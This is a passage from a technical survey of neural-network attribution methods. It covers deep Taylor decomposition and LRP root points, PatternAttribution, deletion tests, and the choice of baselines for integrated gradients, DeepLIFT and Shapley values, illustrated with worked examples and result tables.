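If the average runs over a complete group of symmetries, the result is exactly equivariant. *Playing the network backward* uses transformations that do not form a group (two 10° rotations make a 20° rotation, which is outside the range), so it presents the averaging as optional smoothing with no guarantee. Even exact equivariance would be little evidence of the map's quality, because the average is equivariant for any $e$, including random noise. Crabbé and van der Schaar prove a similar result for invariant explanations and recommend methods that are robust by design over methods made robust by averaging.

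*HiLRP* gives more informative results because it relates changes in the map to changes in the network. As the theorem predicts, its maps were equivariant on an idealised model for which wraparound shifts are an exact symmetry. *HiLRP* also reports tests of shifted images on Swin-T, a pretrained vision transformer that processes images in small windows. Even shifts by whole windows made the network's computation drift by 0.07. The rank correlation between the realigned maps was about 0.90, compared with 0.41 to 0.61 for a gradient map.

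The maps became less consistent as the network's drift grew, which *HiLRP* interprets as a sign that they follow the model rather than the image. The trend is evidence against the idea that the method merely traces edges, since changes inside the network would not affect an edge detector. It is weaker evidence that the maps identify the right features, because a method could respond to the drift and still assign the wrong scores.

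With a nearly symmetric network, an inconsistent map can also be correct, because the network may use different evidence after the input is transformed. A classifier might recognise a dog by its head in one picture and by the grass in the mirror image, and give the same label both times. Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition*, treat inconsistent attributions as a possible defect of the model and train it to remove them. They find the image regions that are sufficient for the prediction, then train the network to rely on the corresponding regions after a flip or rotation.

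On ImageNet-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, this raised the stability of a vision transformer's attributions from 0.14 to 0.27 and lowered the model's accuracy by only 0.28 percentage points. On the larger ImageNet-1K, average accuracy on transformed images rose by 0.55 points for one convolutional network and 0.33 for another. The gains are small, but they suggest that part of the inconsistency came from the models.

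Jiao and colleagues warn against training networks to align just any kind of attribution map. Earlier methods mostly aligned Grad-CAM maps, and a network can learn to produce matching Grad-CAM maps while its predictions remain as sensitive to flips and rotations as before. They therefore selected regions by their measured effect on the output. This approach depends on the attributions already being faithful, which equivariance alone cannot establish.

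## How does the choice of root point decide what LRP reports?

LRP users don't set a baseline, but the scores still depend on a comparison point. In deep Taylor decomposition (DTD), the theory from which several LRP rules derive, this is the root point, a set of inputs to a neuron at which the neuron's relevance is zero. The scores divide the relevance the neuron gains between the root point and its actual inputs. A neuron usually has infinitely many root points, and different ones give different scores. LRP's developers treat the choice as a setting to adjust for good results, while critics argue that a theory with so much freedom can be used to justify any explanation.

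### From a Taylor expansion to a propagation rule

Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015), in *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*, developed the theory because the choice among LRP's rules had until then been mostly heuristic. They begin with the whole network. A first-order Taylor expansion approximates a function near a point $\tilde{x}$ by its value and slopes at that point:

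$$f(x) = f(\tilde{x}) + \sum_i \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\Big|_{\tilde{x}} (x_i - \tilde{x}_i) + \varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ collects the higher-order terms. If $f(\tilde{x}) = 0$, the sum accounts for the whole output apart from $\varepsilon$, and each term can serve as the score of one feature. For a network that detects buildings, a good root point would be the same photograph with the building blurred out. Only the building's pixels would then differ from the original, and the sky and trees would get no score.

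Finding such a point for a deep network takes a slow search that may fail. The search may also end at an image almost identical to the original, because tiny changes to an input can alter a network's output drastically. DTD therefore expands one neuron at a time:

1. Take a neuron whose relevance equals its activation, $R = \max(0, w \cdot x + b)$, and suppose that it is active.
2. Choose a search direction $v$ and move from $x$ along it until the relevance reaches zero. This gives the root point $\tilde{x} = x - t v$ with $t = (w \cdot x + b)/(w \cdot v)$.
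3. Expand the relevance around the root point. The slope is $w$ (at the kink of the ReLU, DTD uses the slope on the active side), so input $i$ gets $w_i (x_i - \tilde{x}_i)$.
4. Substitute the root point, which gives the propagation rule

$$R_i = \frac{w_i v_i}{\sum_{i'} w_{i'} v_{i'}}\, R.$$

The neuron is linear between the root point and the input, so $\varepsilon$ is zero and the scores sum to $R$ for every direction $v$. That leaves only the choice of $v$, and each choice produces a different rule. The table applies five of these rules to the example neuron, $\mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1 - x_2)$ at $(3, 2)$.

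| Rule | Search direction $v_i$ | Root point | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | $x_i$ | (0, 0) | (6, −2) |
| γ rule, γ = 1 | $(1 + \gamma)x_i$ if $w_i \geq 0$, otherwise $x_i$ | (0.6, 1.2) | (4.8, −0.8) |
| z+ rule | $x_i$ if $w_i \geq 0$, otherwise 0 | (1, 2) | (4, 0) |
| w² rule | $w_i$ | (1.4, 2.8) | (3.2, 0.8) |
| zᴮ rule, inputs from 0 to 4 | $x_i$ minus its lower limit if $w_i > 0$, minus its upper limit if $w_i < 0$ | (1.5, 3) | (3, 1) |

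LRP-0 shrinks all the inputs towards zero together. The z+ rule shrinks only the inputs with positive weights until the neuron switches off. It leaves the others unchanged, so the second input gets a score of zero. The γ rule lies between these two, and its root point moves from $(0, 0)$ towards $(1, 2)$ as γ grows.

The w² rule uses the nearest root point and divides the relevance in proportion to the squared weights. The zᴮ rule is for inputs with known limits, such as pixels. It moves each input towards whichever limit lowers the neuron's activation, so the root point is always a possible image.

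All five root points lie on the line $x_2 = 2x_1$, where the neuron's weighted sum is zero. A root point $(s, 2s)$ gives the scores $(6 - 2s,\ 2s - 2)$, so some root point on this line produces any given pair of scores that sums to 4. For one neuron, completeness is therefore the only constraint that the Taylor expansion places on the scores.

The last row has the same scores, $(3, 1)$, as the faulty rule of Bach and colleagues that divided the output in proportion to the absolute size of each contribution. Those scores looked wrong because the second input lowers the output. But the second input is 1 lower than its value at the root point $(1.5, 3)$, which raises the output by 1. Its positive score is therefore correct relative to this root point, though it would be wrong relative to zero. Readers need to know the root point to interpret even the sign of a score.

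### Which root point is best for one layer?

Montavon and colleagues wanted maps whose scores sum to the output and are never negative. They note that these requirements do not determine a single map, since spreading the output evenly over all the pixels would meet both. On the example neuron, the requirements allow every root point from $(1, 2)$ to $(3, 6)$, and so any scores from $(4, 0)$ to $(0, 4)$.

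They also say that a root point should be a possible input, so they recommend the z+ rule for layers that receive ReLU activations (which are never negative), the zᴮ rule for pixels, and the w² rule for inputs that can take any value. This criterion narrows the choice, but more than one root point can meet it. The w² root in the table, for example, has no negative coordinates, so it would also be a possible set of ReLU activations.

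One experiment compared some choices of root point on a network with one hidden layer. Each image contained two handwritten digits side by side, and the network had to detect whether one of them was a 0, 1, 2 or 3. Expanding the whole network around its nearest root point lost a large part of the relevance. With deep Taylor decomposition (DTD), the scores summed to the output under both the w² rule and the zᴮ rule. Both rules gave blurred maps, which aligned well with the digits under zᴮ but imperfectly under w².

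The formula for the w² rule suggests why its maps were misaligned. The shares depend only on the weights, so the example neuron's inputs get 80% and 20% of its relevance whatever their values. At $(2, 0)$, where the output is also 4, the second input would get 0.8 even though it is zero. The image affects a w² map only by determining how much relevance each hidden neuron passes on.

### From one layer to many

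In a deep network, a neuron's relevance also depends on the layers above it. Montavon and colleagues write this relevance as $R_k = a_k c_k$, where $a_k$ is the neuron's activation and $c_k$ is a factor from the upper layers that they treat as a positive constant. The relevance then has the same form as a neuron whose weights and bias are multiplied by $c_k$. This factor cancels in the propagation rule, so the same rules apply at every layer without a search for a root point.

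The argument for treating $c_k$ as constant is that a neuron influences its own factor only indirectly. Montavon and colleagues point out in their 2017 overview that under the z+ rule this influence passes through two nested sums over many neurons, which dilute it. An alternative tested in the original work trains a small extra model to predict the relevance from the activations. On a network with two hidden layers, this alternative produced maps about as good as those from the constant approximation, which needs no training.

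### LRP-0 is gradient × input, unless there are biases

In a ReLU network without biases, LRP-0 gives exactly the same scores as gradient × input. To prove it, let $g_k = \partial f/\partial a_k$ be the slope of the output with respect to neuron $k$, and suppose that $R_k = a_k g_k$ for every neuron in one layer. This holds for the output neuron, whose relevance is $f$ and whose slope is 1. LRP-0 then gives neuron $j$ in the layer below

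$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{a_j w_{jk}}{\sum_{j'} a_{j'} w_{j'k}}\, a_k g_k.$$

For an active neuron without a bias, the denominator equals $a_k$ and cancels the $a_k$ in $R_k = a_k g_k$. An inactive neuron has no relevance to pass on. This leaves $a_j$ times the sum of $w_{jk} g_k$ over the active neurons, and by the chain rule this sum is $g_j$. So $R_j = a_j g_j$, and the same argument applies to each earlier layer down to the input.

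For example, a network can compute $\max(x_1, x_2)$ as half the sum of three hidden neurons, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2)$. At $(3, 2)$ the neurons equal 1, 0 and 5, so their relevances are 0.5, 0 and 2.5. LRP-0 divides the 0.5 between the inputs as $(1.5, -1)$ and the 2.5 as $(1.5, 1)$, for a total of $(3, 0)$. The gradient is $(1, 0)$, so gradient × input also gives $(3, 0)$. The z+ rule divides the 0.5 as $(0.5, 0)$ instead, for a total of $(2, 1)$.

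Biases break the equivalence because the denominator no longer equals the activation. If the example neuron had a bias of −1, its output at $(3, 2)$ would be 3. Gradient × input would still give $(6, -2)$, which sums to 4, while LRP-0 would scale these scores down to $(4.5, -1.5)$. The DTD root point would move from the origin to $(0.75, 0.5)$, where the weighted sum cancels the bias.

A large positive bias can distort the explanation more. If a neuron's inputs contribute 0.1 in total and its bias is 3.9, its activation is 4. Dividing a relevance of 4 among the inputs alone multiplies each contribution by 40, so inputs that hardly affected the neuron seem to explain all of its activation.

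There are two common remedies:

- **Treat the bias as an input.** The bias becomes the weight of an additional input that always equals 1. The denominator equals the activation again, the real inputs get their gradient × input scores, and the biases get the rest.
- **Explain a difference.** The user also runs a comparison input through the network and attributes the difference between the two outputs. A neuron's bias adds the same amount to its weighted sum in both cases and drops out of the difference.

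The first remedy leaves part of the output unexplained by the input. The second avoids this but requires a baseline. Montavon and colleagues used the first for the positive biases of large pretrained image networks. In the networks they trained themselves, they kept all biases at or below zero, which guarantees that the output is zero when all the inputs are zero.

### Learning the root point from data

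In *Learning how to explain neural networks*, Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2017) propose estimating the root point from the data. They argue that an input contains a signal, which carries the information a neuron detects, and a distractor, which only interferes with detecting it. The weights have to cancel the distractor, so they can be large for features that contain no signal.

Kindermans and colleagues show this with two features, $x = y \cdot (1, 0) + \epsilon \cdot (1, 1)$. The quantity to predict, $y$, appears only in the first feature, and an unrelated disturbance $\epsilon$ appears equally in both. The weights $(1, -1)$ recover $y$ by subtracting the second feature from the first. With $y = 1$ and $\epsilon = 2$, the input is $(3, 2)$, and gradient × input gives $(3, -2)$. With $\epsilon = 5$, the input is $(6, 5)$ and the scores become $(6, -5)$, although the prediction is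 still 1. They attribute the speckle in LRP-0 maps to contributions like those of $\epsilon$, which cancel in the forward pass but not in the backward pass.

Their method, PatternAttribution, uses the distractor as the root point. For a linear neuron with output $y = w \cdot x$, it estimates the direction of the signal from the covariance between the inputs and the output:

$$a = \frac{\mathrm{cov}[x, y]}{\mathrm{var}[y]}, \qquad \tilde{x} = x - a y, \qquad R_i = w_i a_i y.$$

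In the example, $\epsilon$ is unrelated to $y$, so $a = (1, 0)$. The root point is $(2, 2)$, which is the distractor, and the scores are $(1, 0)$ for any value of $\epsilon$.

A ReLU neuron needs to cancel the distractor only when it is active, so PatternAttribution estimates a separate direction for those cases. In the notation of *When Explanations Lie* (2019), this is

$$a_+ = \frac{\mathrm{cov}[x,\ w^\top x]}{w^\top \mathrm{cov}[x,\ w^\top x]},$$

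with the covariances computed over inputs for which $w^\top x > 0$. (The original formula differs slightly, because it subtracts the mean output over all inputs instead of the mean over these inputs.) The denominator ensures that the scores sum to the neuron's output. To produce a map, the method runs an ordinary gradient computation with each weight vector $w$ replaced by the entry-by-entry product of $w$ and $a_+$.

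Kindermans and colleagues compared signal directions on VGG-16, an image network. For each neuron, they measured how much information about its output remained in the supposed distractor. In the higher layers, using the weights as the signal direction was not much better than a random direction, and the learned directions did far better.

They also ran a deletion test that replaced patches of 9 × 9 pixels with their average colour. PatternAttribution with the separate direction for active neurons reduced the network's confidence much faster than the other methods. The simpler version, with one direction per neuron, had scored well on the neuron-level measure in the convolutional layers but did worse than gradient × input on the deletion test. A good root point for each neuron therefore doesn't guarantee a good map for the network.

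PatternAttribution also measures something different from most attribution methods. In the two-feature example, setting the second feature to zero would change the prediction from 1 to 3, so that feature's leave-one-out score is −2. PatternAttribution gives the feature a score of zero because it contains no information about $y$. This score is useful to a scientist trying to locate a signal, but misleading to an engineer who wants to know what will happen if a sensor fails. The scores also depend on the data used to estimate the covariances, so the same network can get different maps from different datasets.

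In some problems, the task determines the root point. Kobayashi, Khasanova and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Layer-wise Relevance Propagation for Autoencoders*, studied networks that compress an input and then reconstruct it. A large reconstruction error can indicate an anomaly, such as a damaged hazelnut when the network was trained on undamaged ones. The error is zero only if the reconstruction equals the original input, so the original is the only possible root point.

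For the mean squared error, the slope at this point is also zero, so a first-order expansion would assign no relevance to anything. Kobayashi and colleagues therefore use the second-order term, which gives each of the $m$ output neurons its own squared error divided by $m$. This determines the rule only for the last step, and they still had to choose among the usual rules for the layers below.

### Are the root points valid in a deep network?

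Sixt and Landgraf (2022), in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, examined what happens when the expansion is repeated through many layers. They did this because other researchers had cited DTD as a reason to trust LRP. One group praised LRP's "theoretical underpinning making it a trustworthy and robust explanation method", but some of the rules DTD justifies produce maps that barely respond to a network's later layers.

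A ReLU network divides its input space into linear regions, and the gradient is constant within each one. A first-order expansion is exact if the root point and the input lie in the same region. If they don't, the gradients may be entirely different, and the error has no bound. Sixt and Landgraf's first result is a proof that expanding layer by layer does not relax this condition. The root point for a layer must lie in the same linear region as the layer's actual input. These are the regions of the whole remaining network up to the output. Their number can grow exponentially with depth, so they may be tiny. This weakens the original argument for DTD, that root points are easier to find one layer at a time.

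Two neurons in sequence show how a standard rule can violate the condition. Let $h = \mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1 - x_2)$ and $y = \mathrm{ReLU}(h - 1)$. At $(3, 2)$, $h$ is 4 and $y$ is 3. The z+ rule passes the relevance of 3 to $h$, so $c = 3/4$. If $c$ were constant, the relevance of $h$ would reach zero when $h$ does, at the root point $(1, 2)$. But $y$ reaches zero earlier, at $(1.5, 2)$, and stays zero as $x_1$ falls to 1. An expansion of $y$ around $(1, 2)$ would give both inputs a score of zero because the slope there is zero.

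The z+ rule still returns $(3, 0)$, the correct result for the root point $(1.5, 2)$. An invalid root point therefore undermines the derivation of a map, but the map may still be correct. The example is extreme because a chain of single neurons has no wide layers to dilute the changes in $c$.

Restricting biases to zero or below has the same problem. With a bias of −1, a neuron's output at the origin is zero, as intended, but its slope there is also zero. Sixt and Landgraf conclude that the origin is not a valid root point for any input that activates the neuron.

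#### Fixed and moving root points

The next two results form a dilemma. Suppose first that the root points are locally constant, meaning that they stay fixed when the input changes slightly. Sixt and Landgraf prove that DTD then reduces to

$$R(x) = R(\tilde{x}) + \nabla f(x) \odot (x - \tilde{x}),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. With the root point at zero and no relevance there, this is gradient × input. With another root point, it is the same method measured from a different zero. Fixed root points would be a sensible choice, since one search per linear region would be enough. But DTD's developers wanted something more stable than the gradient, and in this case all the layer-by-layer machinery only reproduces it.

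Root points can also move with the input, as they do under the z+ rule. When the example neuron's input changes from $(3, 2)$ to $(3, 3)$, its z+ root moves from $(1, 2)$ to $(1.5, 3)$. A layer's relevance contains the factor $a - \tilde{a}(a)$, and the expansion one layer further down differentiates this factor. For a single variable, the derivative is $1 - \partial \tilde{a}/\partial a$. The theory does not restrict how the root point moves within its region, so the second term can take any value, and so can the scores in the layers below. Sixt and Landgraf conclude that DTD can justify almost any explanation.

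The propagation rule makes it easy to give one neuron's inputs any shares $p_i$ that sum to 1, provided that no weight is zero. Choosing $v_i = p_i / w_i$ makes the rule's denominator 1, so each input gets $p_i R$. For example, the direction $(0.125, -0.75)$ leads to the root point $(2.5, 5)$ and gives the example neuron's inputs the scores $(1, 3)$. In a fully connected network with one hidden layer, using the same shares for every hidden neuron would reproduce any map that sums to the output, even the hand-drawn cat from the input-shift experiment.

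This is a strong objection to treating DTD as a reason to trust explanations, but a weaker one to any particular rule. Someone who uses the z+ rule throughout cannot make the heatmap show a cat, because the rule fixes the direction in advance. However, the theory gives no reason to prefer that direction. Sixt and Landgraf contrast DTD with Shapley values, a game-theoretic method of sharing credit that follows uniquely from four axioms, whereas DTD has no comparable set. DTD's recommended restrictions on root points are also loose in practice, and the γ rule can lead to root points with negative coordinates, which the ReLU neurons in the layer below could never output.

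With a smooth activation function such as Softplus, a rounded version of ReLU, the expansion would not be confined to a tiny linear region and could start from any point. But it would then need higher-order terms to be accurate. Sixt and Landgraf's fourth result is that each repetition of the expansion also adds another order of derivatives, up to the $n$th order for a network with $n$ layers. They note that nobody knows how such chains of derivatives behave.

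#### A test on 1,000 inputs

Sixt and Landgraf then checked how often the standard rules pick valid root points. They built a three-layer ReLU network with ten inputs and ten neurons per hidden layer, and gave it random weights and non-positive biases. For 1,000 random inputs with an output above 0.1, they computed the root points explicitly and compared the network's gradient at each root point with its gradient at the input. Equal gradients are necessary but not sufficient for two points to lie in the same linear region.

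If the theory held, the gradients at the root point and the input would be equal in 100% of cases, but this was not true for any of the four rules tested (LRP-0, γ, w² and z+). For the γ rule with γ = 1, only 38.70% of the root points had the same gradient as the input. This rule failed a different check in another 13.85% of comparisons, where the network's output was exactly the same at the root point as at the input, so the difference between the two points cannot explain the output.

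The counterexample comes from a small, untrained network. It refutes a general claim that the root points are valid, but it doesn't show how often they are invalid in trained networks. Sixt and Landgraf expect larger networks to do worse because they have more linear regions.

### Choosing rules by their results

LRP's developers had always relied on experiments as well as theory, and the 2015 work compared the DTD rules with the older heuristic ones. The DTD maps looked similar across networks and datasets, whereas the best settings for the older rules differed from case to case. With $\alpha = 2$, for example, the αβ rule produced a large amount of negative relevance on the handwritten digits. However, the older rules gave sharper maps and assigned very little relevance to irrelevant parts of the image. Montavon and colleagues could not explain this advantage and left the question to future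 work.

In their 2017 overview, Montavon and colleagues recommend starting with the DTD rules and switching to the αβ rule with $\alpha = 2$ if the maps are too diffuse or need negative scores. If neither works, they suggest trying more rules and selecting the best with a deletion test. They also suggest adapting the network to the method by using few fully connected layers and no positive biases.

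Their main argument for the DTD rules is stability. Under the z+ rule, the credit for $\max(x_1, x_2)$ does not jump from one input to the other at a tie. Sixt and Landgraf's result implies that fixed root points could not achieve this, because they only reproduce the jumps in the gradient. The main practical benefit of the rules therefore comes from the freedom to choose root points that Sixt and Landgraf criticise.

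By 2019, the same group had, in another overview, replaced the single rule for all hidden layers with a mixture of LRP-0, LRP-ε and the γ rule, so that a user can suppress noise in some layers and spread relevance over whole features in others. The overview advises users "to ask the human what kind of explanation is most understandable for him". Sixt and Landgraf object that this leaves the choice of root point entirely to the user. The advice also encourages users to make the mistake of accepting a map because it looks sensible.

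Researchers still select rules with a deletion test, which is less subjective. In *Attribution-Based Diagnostics for Single-Cell Foundation Models*, Rezaei Jafari, Lazard and colleagues (2026) explained how three large networks identify a cell's type from the activity of its genes. Two were versions of Cell2Sentence, a language model that takes a list of gene names as input, and the third was scGPT, which takes gene names together with activity levels. All three are transformers, which use an operation called attention to determine how strongly each gene influences the others. LRP needs additional rules for attention. The AH rule treats the attention strengths as constants, while AttnLRP also passes relevance through them.

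For each method, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues removed genes in both orders and computed the area between the two curves. A higher score is better, and a random ranking scores about zero.

| Network | LRP with the AH rule | LRP with AttnLRP | Gradient × input | Integrated gradients | Random ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell2Sentence (Pythia-410M) | 1.198 | 1.283 | −0.600 | 1.160 | 0.013 |
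| Cell2Sentence (Gemma2-2B) | 1.085 | 0.945 | −0.121 | 0.068 | 0.005 |
| scGPT | 4.948 | 5.140 | 0.268 | −1.576 | −0.008 |

The comparison used the better set of LRP rules for each network, which was the AH rule for Gemma2-2B and AttnLRP for the other two. Both versions of LRP beat every other method on all three networks, so LRP's advantage did not depend on choosing the better version afterwards. Gradient × input did worse than a random ranking on both versions of Cell2Sentence. In a simple ReLU network, gradient × input gives the same result as LRP-0, so the large gap between gradient × input and LRP here shows how much the propagation rules can matter.

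If a deletion test was used to choose the rules, a good result on the same test is no longer independent evidence for the map. The test also misses much of what depends on the root point, because it uses only the order of the relevance scores. For the example neuron, it could rule out the root point $(2.5, 5)$, because that point reverses the order, but it could not determine whether the second input's score should be −2, 0 or 1.

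## How much does the baseline matter for integrated gradients and similar methods?

Changing the baseline in integrated gradients can move all the attribution from one feature to another. Users choose this comparison point directly, whereas LRP users choose a root point indirectly, by picking a propagation rule. Experiments on images, tables and text have not found a baseline that works best everywhere. Some researchers treat dependence on the baseline as a defect. Others reply that every explanation compares what happened with some alternative, so users should pick the baseline that fits their question.

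### Why this output rather than another?

The scores of integrated gradients sum to $f(x) - f(x')$, where $x'$ is the baseline, so they explain why the output is $f(x)$ rather than $f(x')$. For the example neuron at $(3, 2)$, where the output is 4, the baseline $(0, 0)$ gives the scores $(6, -2)$. The baseline $(3, 0)$, where the output is 6, gives $(0, -2)$. Here the first input scores 0 because it is 3 at both the input point and the baseline, so it cannot explain the difference in output.

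Even linear models have this dependence. Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff point out in *Carefully choose the baseline* (2022) that the model $\sum_i w_i x_i$ has no single correct attribution. The attribution to feature $i$ is $w_i(x_i - x_i')$, where $x_i'$ is the feature's baseline value, and this equals the more obvious $w_i x_i$ when the baseline is zero. If the baseline is the average of the data, the scores show which departures from the average affected the output.

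For images, the usual baseline is black. A pixel that equals its baseline value has $x_i - x_i' = 0$, so with this baseline every black pixel gets a score of zero, whatever the gradient is. Suppose a model detects a dark mark on a light background by computing $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$, where $x_1$ is the brightness of the background and $x_2$ the brightness of the mark, from 0 (black) to 1 (white). For a black mark on a white background, $(1, 0)$, the output is 1. The table gives the scores for several baselines.

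| Baseline | Output at the baseline | Score of background | Score of mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black, (0, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| White, (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Strong blur, (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Most distant image, (0, 1) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Random noise, averaged over many draws | 0.17 on average | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Training images, half with the mark and half all white | 0.5 on average | 0 | 0.5 |

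The mark that the model is built to detect gets no credit with the black baseline and all the credit with the white one. The model outputs 0 for both baselines, so the baseline's output alone does not determine the scores.

Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, examined maps for Inception V4, a network that classifies photographs. With a black baseline, the map for a killer whale left out the black parts of the animal. A baseline of any other single colour likewise misses pixels of that colour. They also describe a medical model that has learned that low blood sugar is dangerous. With a baseline of zeros, blood sugar would get a score of 0 for a patient whose level was 0, even though that level would be fatal.

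The blind spot arises because a baseline represents missing information, which a map should not highlight as important. But black can mean either that a pixel is missing or that the object is black.

### What the alternatives do to the map

Sturmfels and colleagues examined several alternatives to a single-colour baseline, each with its own side effects. One of these, the maximum distance baseline, sets each pixel to whichever extreme is further from its actual value, so no pixel can match its baseline. But the result is a harsh negative of the original image, so it contains a lot of information about that image and represents missing information poorly.

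A blurred copy of the image is a baseline closer to the usual idea of missing detail. It favours edges and fine texture, because a pixel that resembles its neighbours barely changes when the image is blurred and so gets a low score. A random noise baseline doesn't favour edges or texture, but some of its pixels will happen to be close to the image's pixels, and the low scores at those points leave speckles in the map.

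Averaging the maps from many random baselines removes the speckles. This method is called expected gradients:

$$\mathrm{EG}_i(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim D}\big[\mathrm{IG}_i(x, x')\big],$$

where $D$ is the distribution that supplies the baselines. The scores sum to the output minus the average output over the baselines. They need more samples to settle than a single baseline does, and the user now has to choose a distribution instead of an image.

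One natural choice for $D$ is the training data. In the table, this gives the background a score of zero, because it is white in every training image and so doesn't distinguish this image from the others. Expected gradients averages maps over real training images instead of using the average training image as a single baseline, which for photographs would be a grey blur unlike any of them. The points along each path are still unnatural blends of two images.

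Another choice of baseline is Gaussian noise centred on the image. Expected gradients then comes close to the version of SmoothGrad that multiplies gradients by the input. Sturmfels and colleagues suggest this explains why SmoothGrad's maps look smooth. The noise changes each pixel independently, so the network can no longer use one pixel as a proxy for its neighbours.

### Which baseline scores best?

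Sturmfels and colleagues compared the baselines with a deletion test on 1,000 correctly classified photographs. They replaced the highest-scoring pixels with either an average value or blurred pixels. Training images and uniform noise did better than most other baselines. The blurred baseline did equally well when the test also used blur to remove pixels.

That exception points to a general problem with such comparisons. A deletion test favours whichever baseline resembles its own way of removing pixels. In the example of the dark mark, the black baseline ranks the background first. Its map passes if the test paints the background black, which lowers the output from 1 to 0, but fails if the test paints it white, which changes nothing. The white baseline has the opposite results, because painting the mark lowers the output only if the paint is white.

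Sturmfels and colleagues also removed a single box around each map's centre of mass. In this test, all the baselines scored about the same, and only slightly better than random noise. Objects in these photographs are usually near the middle, so even a random map's centre of mass tends to be near the object.

The ranking of baselines changed on tabular data. In *On Baselines for Local Feature Attributions* (2021), Haug, Zürn and colleagues tested six kinds of baseline with four attribution methods on five datasets, including spam emails and credit card fraud. They replaced the highest-scoring features with random noise and recorded how much the classifier's F1 score fell. Uniform noise, which had done well on photographs, and the maximum distance baseline often did no better than a random control. Samples of the training data, Gaussian noise, a constant and a blurred input all did well, but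 none was best in every case.

Haug and colleagues suggest that the weak baselines lie too far from the real data. For example, a patient record with every field drawn at random may describe an impossible patient. Their constant baseline may have benefited from the standardisation of the continuous features, which makes zero their average value. On the fraud data, all the baselines did equally well.

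A test with known right answers also favours baselines close to the data. *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (Morasso, Dolci and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Arras and colleagues in which a baseline of zeros gave poor and unreliable results, and the average image and the average colour gave better ones.

The choice of baseline sometimes has little effect on test results. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) compared four baselines for a text model: zeros, a placeholder for hidden words, the filler used to pad short texts, and an average. Removing the highest-scoring words, or keeping only them, gave very similar results for all four. This suggests that the highest-scoring words were much the same for each baseline, but such tests reveal little about the size or sign of the scores. The model's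 output differed across the four baselines, so the scores had to sum to different totals.

### Where the baseline enters DeepLIFT and Shapley values

DeepLIFT, a method by Shrikumar and colleagues, runs both the input and a baseline through the network and explains the difference between the two outputs. Suppose a neuron's weighted sum is $z$ for the input and $z'$ for the baseline, and its outputs are $y$ and $y'$. DeepLIFT's basic rule, called Rescale, replaces the neuron's gradient with its average slope between the two cases:

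$$m = \frac{y - y'}{z - z'}$$

The method then backpropagates through the network as usual, but with these slopes, and multiplies each feature's result by $x_i - x_i'$. For the dark mark with the most distant baseline, $z$ goes from −1 to 1 and $y$ from 0 to 1. The slope is 0.5, so both pixels get 0.5, as they do with integrated gradients.

The scores satisfy completeness, and DeepLIFT avoids the problem of flat regions without computing gradients at many points on a path. DeepLIFT and integrated gradients can differ in deeper networks. Sarpong and Commey note that the Rescale rule approaches integrated gradients when the input changes in very small steps, because the average slope over a tiny distance is approximately the gradient.

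Shapley values, which come from game theory, add the features one at a time. A feature's score is the average change in the output when it joins, over every possible order of joining. In a formula,

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(d - |S| - 1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big],$$

where $d$ is the number of features, $S$ is a set of features that have already joined, and $v(S)$ is the model's output when only those features are present. Most models cannot run with features missing, so something has to fill the gaps, and this is where the baseline enters. Sarpong and Commey distinguish three ways to do it:

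- **One baseline.** Each absent feature takes its value from a fixed input, such as a black image. For the dark mark, this gives the same scores as integrated gradients for each of the four fixed baselines in the table.
- **Marginal values.** The absent features take their values from many other examples, regardless of the features that are present, and the outputs are averaged.
- **Conditional values.** The absent features take only values that are plausible given the features that are present.

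Marginal and conditional values agree only if the features are independent. Suppose two features are always equal in the data, both 0 half the time and both 2 the other half, and the model outputs the first feature and ignores the second. At $(2, 2)$, the marginal scores are $(1, 0)$. The conditional scores are $(0.5, 0.5)$, because learning that the second feature is 2 reveals that the first is too. Conditional values therefore give credit to a feature that the model never uses. Marginal values avoid this, but they require running the model on combinations such as $(0, 2)$ that never occur in the data.

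Computing exact Shapley values requires the model's output for every subset of features. This is infeasible for most problems with more than 15 or 20 features, according to *Toward Explainable AI for Regression Models* (Letzgus, Wagner and colleagues, 2021). SHAP, a widely used family of methods, approximates these values. KernelSHAP samples subsets, while Deep SHAP computes Shapley values for small parts of a network and passes them backward.

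### Regression needs an explicit reference value

A classifier's decision boundary, where the evidence for a class is zero, is a natural point of comparison, but a regression model, which predicts a quantity such as a price or a temperature, has no equivalent. Letzgus and colleagues argue that the user should therefore choose a reference value, an output to compare the prediction with. They advise against applying methods designed for classifiers to regression without changes.

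One of their examples is a network that estimates people's ages from photographs. If it predicts 62 years, an explanation relative to an age of zero would mostly concern features that make someone look like an adult at all. In an explanation relative to 55, the scores would sum to 7 years and could show what makes this person look older than 55.

Getting this explanation from LRP requires a reference point, such as a face that the network predicts to be 55 years old. Subtracting 55 from the output is not enough, because the rules divide any starting relevance in the same proportions. Starting with 7 instead of 62 would only shrink all the scores by the same factor. The network could predict an age of 55 for many faces, so the reference value narrows the choice of reference point but does not determine it.

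Mamalakis and colleagues tested how much the choice of baseline matters in climate science. They trained a small network on simulations of the years 1850 to 2100. The network took a map of one year's temperatures and estimated the global average temperature without the effect of natural fluctuations such as El Niño. For the map of 2022 in one simulation, it predicted 15.4°C. They explained this prediction using four baselines.

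| Baseline | Output at the baseline | Sum of the scores | Regions with the largest scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| All zeros | About 0°C | 15.4°C | Most of the globe between 55°S and 55°N, parts of Antarctica |
| Average of 1850–1880 | 14.1°C | 1.3°C | Himalayas, eastern Asia, the Americas, Southern Ocean, northern Pacific |
| The year 2025 | 15.7°C | −0.3°C | Northern Pacific, Southern Ocean |
| Average of 2070–2100 | 18.0°C | −2.6°C | Himalayas, eastern Asia, North America, Southern Ocean, northern Pacific |

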